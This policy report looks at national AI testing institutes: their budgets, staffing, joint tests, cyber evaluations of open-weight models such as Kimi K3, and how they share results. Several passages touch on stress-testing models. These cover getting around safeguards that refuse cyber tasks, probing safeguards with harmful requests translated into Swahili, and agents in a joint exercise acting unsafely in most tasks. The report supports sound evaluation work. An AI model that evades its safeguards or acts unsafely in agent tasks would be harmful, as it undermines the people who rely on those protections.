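Outsiders can find it hard to tell why an institute has withheld a result. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented an executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. The newspaper linked the decision to growing concern about national security, but its sources said some officials saw it as an attempt by the National Cyber Director and his allies to gain more say over the tests.

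## How unequal the institutes are, and what they can share

When CAISI stopped publishing its assessments, other governments lost results that most of them would probably struggle to reproduce. An institute's capacity is what it can test with its own people, money and information. It has seven parts:

- **Technical staff** build scaffolds, improve prompts and read transcripts.
- **A computing budget** pays for long runs and for hosting open-weight models.
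- **Domain experts**, such as virologists, write realistic tasks and check the graders.
- **Classified threat information** helps testers imitate what a hostile state could do.
- **Secure facilities** let them contain agents and store hazardous results.
- **Languages** matter because only people who speak a language well can judge a model's answers in it.
- **Agreements with developers** provide early versions, helpful-only versions and technical advice.

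An institute can buy computing power within days, but it takes much longer to hire experts, get them security clearances and earn a developer's trust.

### What official figures show

The table compares ten institutes using official information from 2025 and 2026, apart from the American agreements and two of the joint American evaluations, which date from 2024. NIST (2026) gives the American budget. The Canadian figure is a yearly average, calculated from the C$50 million over five years given in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). "Joint test" refers to the July 2025 exercise described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

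| Institute | Yearly budget | Agreements with developers | Languages contributed to joint tests | Published evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Unknown | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | Unknown | Many, including GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview |
| US | $11 million | Anthropic, OpenAI | Unknown | Kimi K2 Thinking; o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Kimi K3 with the UK |
| EU AI Office | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Joint test; others unknown |
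| Japan | Unknown | Unknown | Japanese | Joint test; others unknown |
| Singapore | Unknown | Unknown | English | Joint test; others unknown |
| South Korea | Unknown | Unknown | Korean | Joint test; others unknown |
| Canada | C$10 million | Cohere | Cantonese, Farsi, Telugu | Joint test; others unknown |
| France | Unknown | Unknown | French | Joint test; others unknown |
| India | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
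| Australia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Joint test; others unknown |

A cell marked "unknown" doesn't mean that the institute has no money or has published nothing. Staff numbers would be the most useful comparison, but current figures are unknown for all ten institutes. AISI's count of more than 30 researchers is from May 2024, which is too old to use. India's institute is the only one of the ten outside the institutes' international network.

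The budgets are hard to compare because the institutes spend them differently. Canada's budget pays for outside research, through the research charity CIFAR, and for projects at the National Research Council. Those projects include deepfake detection and safe robots, so only part of the C$10 million goes to testing language models.

### What $11 million buys

In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the budget of the American centre, CAISI, at $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, which implies that AISI gets around $80 million. The think tank IFP, which wants Congress to give CAISI more money, arrived at $15 million for the US by adding half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years.

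IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. It adds 10% for other overheads, then 10% of that total for contracts and 8% for computing. On these assumptions, $11 million pays for about two dozen people and $750,000 of computing. That much computing would buy nearly 9,000 long cyber runs at $85 each, far more than two dozen people could check. Staff therefore seem to limit testing more than computing does, at least for cyber tests.

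According to IFP, CAISI would need $26 million a year for a basic programme, and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The administration requested $28 million for the 2027 fiscal year, but Congress was still considering the request when NIST reported it in June.

The US government can do more than CAISI's budget suggests, because other agencies have their own experts and secrets. Senator Budd's office (2026) notes that President Trump's June executive order gives tasks to the Treasury Secretary and the director of the National Security Agency. But Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some officials thought the order assigned work that CAISI was already doing. Agencies also had uneven access to models. IFP says that the agency responsible for protecting critical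 infrastructure still didn't have Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

Money also can't quickly make up for instability. AP reports that CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026 and that the successor resigned after a few months. In October, CNA relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Some critics told AP that the move could lead officials to alter or mute findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

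### A small institute and a new closed model

Suppose an institute with ten technical staff learns of a closed model on the day of its public release. It has no agreement with the developer, so it has to test the model as an ordinary customer, with the safeguards on.

The staff run the model on 100 public CTFs. It solves 20, fails 30 and refuses 50. Its success rate without safeguards would be 20% if it could have solved none of the tasks it refused, and 70% if it could have solved them all. Repeating the test won't narrow this range unless the staff find a way round the safeguards.

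The institute can do much better on a question about safeguards in its own language. Suppose its staff write 200 harmful requests in English and translate them into Swahili. The model gives harmful answers to 5% of the English requests and 20% of the Swahili ones, a difference of 15 percentage points with a margin of error of about 6. The staff need good translators and people who can judge the answers, but no help from the developer. The developer can then repair the weakness, which a larger institute without Swahili speakers might have missed.

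It can also test a product built on the model, such as a chatbot that a ministry plans to use. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more such testing because people mostly use AI through applications. Ten people could probably test the chatbot, especially if the ministry gives them its instructions and tools.

But the institute can't show that the closed model lacks a dangerous ability. It would have to rely on a larger institute's result, and it might not be able to see the tasks used to test the model.

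### When everyone can download the model

With open-weight models, every institute can get the same files on the same day, and no developer or foreign government can take them back. What an institute can learn then depends mainly on its capacity. The institute still needs powerful computers to run the model, or a company to host it. NAAIMES warns that institutes hosting a model themselves are particularly likely to run it in a degraded state, for example because of a software bug. It advises them to check a few results against the developer's published scores before starting the full test.

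Chinese developers have released many of the leading open-weight models, and CAISI's remit includes analysing Chinese models. After testing DeepSeek V3.1, CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, on hacking, programming, science and mathematics. NIST reports that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released but still behind the leading American ones. It was only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 at hacking and mathematics.

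CAISI and UK AISI tested its successor, Kimi K3, together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release and before Moonshot had published the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, the two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests. Access to an open-weight model is therefore not always equal in the first days after release, when governments most want an answer. Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

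| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Most capable US models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Not given as a single figure |
| Full control of the program's code, out of 41 tasks | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress in The Last Ones, out of 32 steps | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The model gets credit for each stage of turning the flaw into an attack. Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage, where an attacker can run any code, in any of the 41 tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of such flaws, testers could rule out a success rate above about 7%, but only for the way they ran the model.

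Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Its average of 17 steps includes that success, so the other nine attempts averaged just over 15. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

The two institutes also put the models on a common scale using an approach inspired by item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In its simplest form, a model with ability *A* has a probability *p* of solving a task of difficulty *D*, where

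*p* / (1 − *p*) = 10^((*A* − *D*)/400)

An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success on a task by ten, which would raise a 20% chance to 71%. In principle, institutes with different test sets can use such a scale to compare models, as long as some models have been tested on both sets. Kimi K3's position on the scale was less certain than the other models' because it was based on ExploitBench alone.

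The timing of the assessment is hard to explain, since officials had told CAISI only a month earlier to stop publishing. They may have made an exception for a Chinese model or for joint work.

### How far open models trail

AISI estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that performs most like an open one and comparing their release dates. In July 2026 it put the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

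On 70 short tasks, with five attempts each and a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. The lag was longer on cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

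The token cap doesn't seem to explain the shorter lag on short tasks. AISI matched the open models to the same closed ones when it used all 96 tasks and a cap of 50 million tokens. But it made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so the true lag may be a little shorter. The estimate could also easily be off by a month or two, because it depends on when the matching closed model happened to be released.

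The lag gives defenders some time to prepare. If a closed model can carry out a new kind of attack in April, an open model with the same ability might arrive between August and November. AISI cautions that its estimate does not show whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. An early hint comes from Kimi K3, whose 17 steps in The Last Ones put it just above Opus 4.6, which was about five months old, and well below Mythos Preview's 22.

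A small institute could download GLM-5.2 and afford the tokens, since ten long runs would cost about $460. It would have more trouble getting a private cyber range or the 70 tasks. Without them, it could still test the model on public benchmarks, though some of the answers may be in the training data.

### What happened when the institutes tested together

The institutes' network held joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. UK AISI lists participants in the third from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK, but not the US. The main aim of that test was to learn how to test agents, and the organisers did not name the models used.

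Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks with about 1,200 simulated tools, in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people who knew the languages checked their judgements.

The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. The best result in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. The agents were slightly safer in English on average, but not for every model or type of task. In an earlier exercise that used conversations instead of agents, the highest rates were about 99%. This suggests that agents are harder to make safe, but does not prove it, because the models and topics were different.

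The judges disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. This can change the result a great deal. If people rate 40 of 100 runs as safe, a judge that wrongly clears 18 unsafe runs and wrongly fails 5 safe ones will rate 53 as safe. An institute that has no speakers of the language won't notice these errors. Translation also raised unexpected questions, such as whether to translate the names of the tools as well as the instructions.

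AISI led the cyber work. The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on two public sets of capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), starting from the same settings of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a temperature of 0.7. Each then changed some of the settings. Australia and the EU AI Office also analysed transcripts, as did Canada, Kenya and South Korea, which could therefore help check tests they had not run.

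Earlier exercises had found that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". This time the effects were more mixed:

- One model's accuracy fell as the temperature rose, while the other's hardly changed.
- Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. One model gave up early, and the other kept going but made little use of the extra tokens.
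- Changing a single tool or prompt had no significant effect on success.
- The models ran into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed.

The last point could matter more than the other three. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and runs into a fault in 24 of its 60 failures, its score without the faults could be between 40% and 64%. It would probably be closer to 40%, because the model could still have solved those 24 tasks another way.

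The result on token limits also became outdated within a few months, when newer models made good use of far more than 5 million tokens. An institute that had adopted the 2025 limit as its standard would soon have underestimated those models. UK AISI's advice to try several limits on a comparable model before choosing one was more durable.

### What the institutes agree on

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and changed the network's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a sharper focus on the science of testing, with the UK as coordinator.

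The members' conclusions appeared in February 2026 in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that testers should state their purpose in advance, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. They also agreed that even a poorly funded institute should check the quality of its results, for instance by reading transcripts, and that tests should account for different languages and cultures.

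They left open some questions that matter more for dangerous abilities, including whether every test needs a threat model. Without a threat model, an institute can report a benchmark score that has no clear connection to any threat. They also hadn't settled what to prioritize when resources are short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test whole AI systems.

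Members took up three of these questions before their July meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French institute's advice to work out which decision a test will inform, and what result would change it, before spending much. The institute also advises starting with a light test and going deeper only if testers see a signal. This saves money, but a light test can miss an ability, which is also a weakness of AISI's tiers.

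The network also published its first guide to good practice. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says the guide drew on the members' experience. The guide covers existing automated tests but leaves out building new tests, interpreting results, expert red-teaming, uplift studies and most of the special problems of testing agents. These are the areas where small institutes need the most help. NAAIMES also leaves open whether versions of a test that use less computing count as good practice.

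Institutes that agree on methods still have national interests. NIST wrote in February that CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the network. This need not make the shared methods worse, but it gives members a reason not to assume that they will always share models or results.

### Specialists, shared tools and testers in every country

Institutes have good reason to specialise. If ten institutes each spent five months building a range like Zero Energy, they would use more than four years of team time on ten overlapping networks. Instead, one could maintain cyber ranges, another could run biology tests, and others could cover languages the first two don't know.

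Institutes can also pool their runs, but only if they ran the same model in the same way. Three institutes that each see ten failures can then count them as thirty. This is one reason the joint cyber test used common settings.

Shared software makes this easier. AISI released Inspect, its testing framework, in 2024, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes now use it. AISI's Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, made more of the software behind its tests public. A new institute can use these tools instead of spending its first year building its own, and other institutes can read its logs.

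But if every institute uses the same tool, a bug in it can affect all their results. Two institutes that run the same faulty task will probably agree and both be wrong. It would help if some institutes kept using other frameworks, such as Singapore's Moonshot, or at least wrote their own tasks. Free software also doesn't include AISI's most valuable resources, which are its private tasks and the people who know how to get a model to perform at its best.

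Secrecy limits how much of the rest the institutes can share. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as other institutes, and for the developer. A method for defeating a model's safeguards could go to the developer and members of the network, while the public gets only a general description. For a set of questions about weapons, the Canadian institute suggests sharing how experts wrote and checked the questions, perhaps with some harmless invented examples.

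Sharing works only if the recipient can protect what it gets. A small institute without secure facilities may be a trusted partner but still a poor place to keep a working attack. Every extra copy also makes the questions more likely to leak into a future model's training data. Some tasks based on government intelligence will probably never leave the country where they were written, so partners can see the scores but can't check whether the tasks were any good.

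Access to models is even harder to share than tests. In April 2024 the UK and the US announced an agreement that included sharing access to models, but the White House still made its US-first request in September 2026. Two months before that request, the two governments had been testing Kimi K3 together. Cooperation seems easiest on a rival country's open models, when neither side has a company or a head start to protect.

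More testers would not have helped Britain during the interruption. AISI already had skilled staff and, if AP's comparison is right, several times the American centre's budget, but it didn't have the models. National testers are most useful for work that doesn't depend on a foreign developer, such as testing open-weight models, how models perform in local languages, and the systems a government buys. They can also judge whether a partner's report supports its conclusions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that some uses in critical infrastructure will need domestic evaluators.

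Relying on one or two large institutes is also risky. During August and September 2026, AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests and CAISI was under orders not to publish. For most of that time, a government that depended on those two for public evidence would have learned little about new models' hacking abilities. Two or three institutes in different countries, each with its own cyber range, would cost more than one but would be less likely to all stop at once. Other countries could manage with a small team that can rerun public tests and ask hard questions about private ones.

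Such a team would still depend on its partners for access to closed models. AISI says its May 2026 agreement with the Australian institute covers good practice in testing and the exchange of research findings, but its summary doesn't mention access to models. Australia would get AISI's published methods even without the agreement, but it may have no right to test a model that a developer has given only to the British institute.
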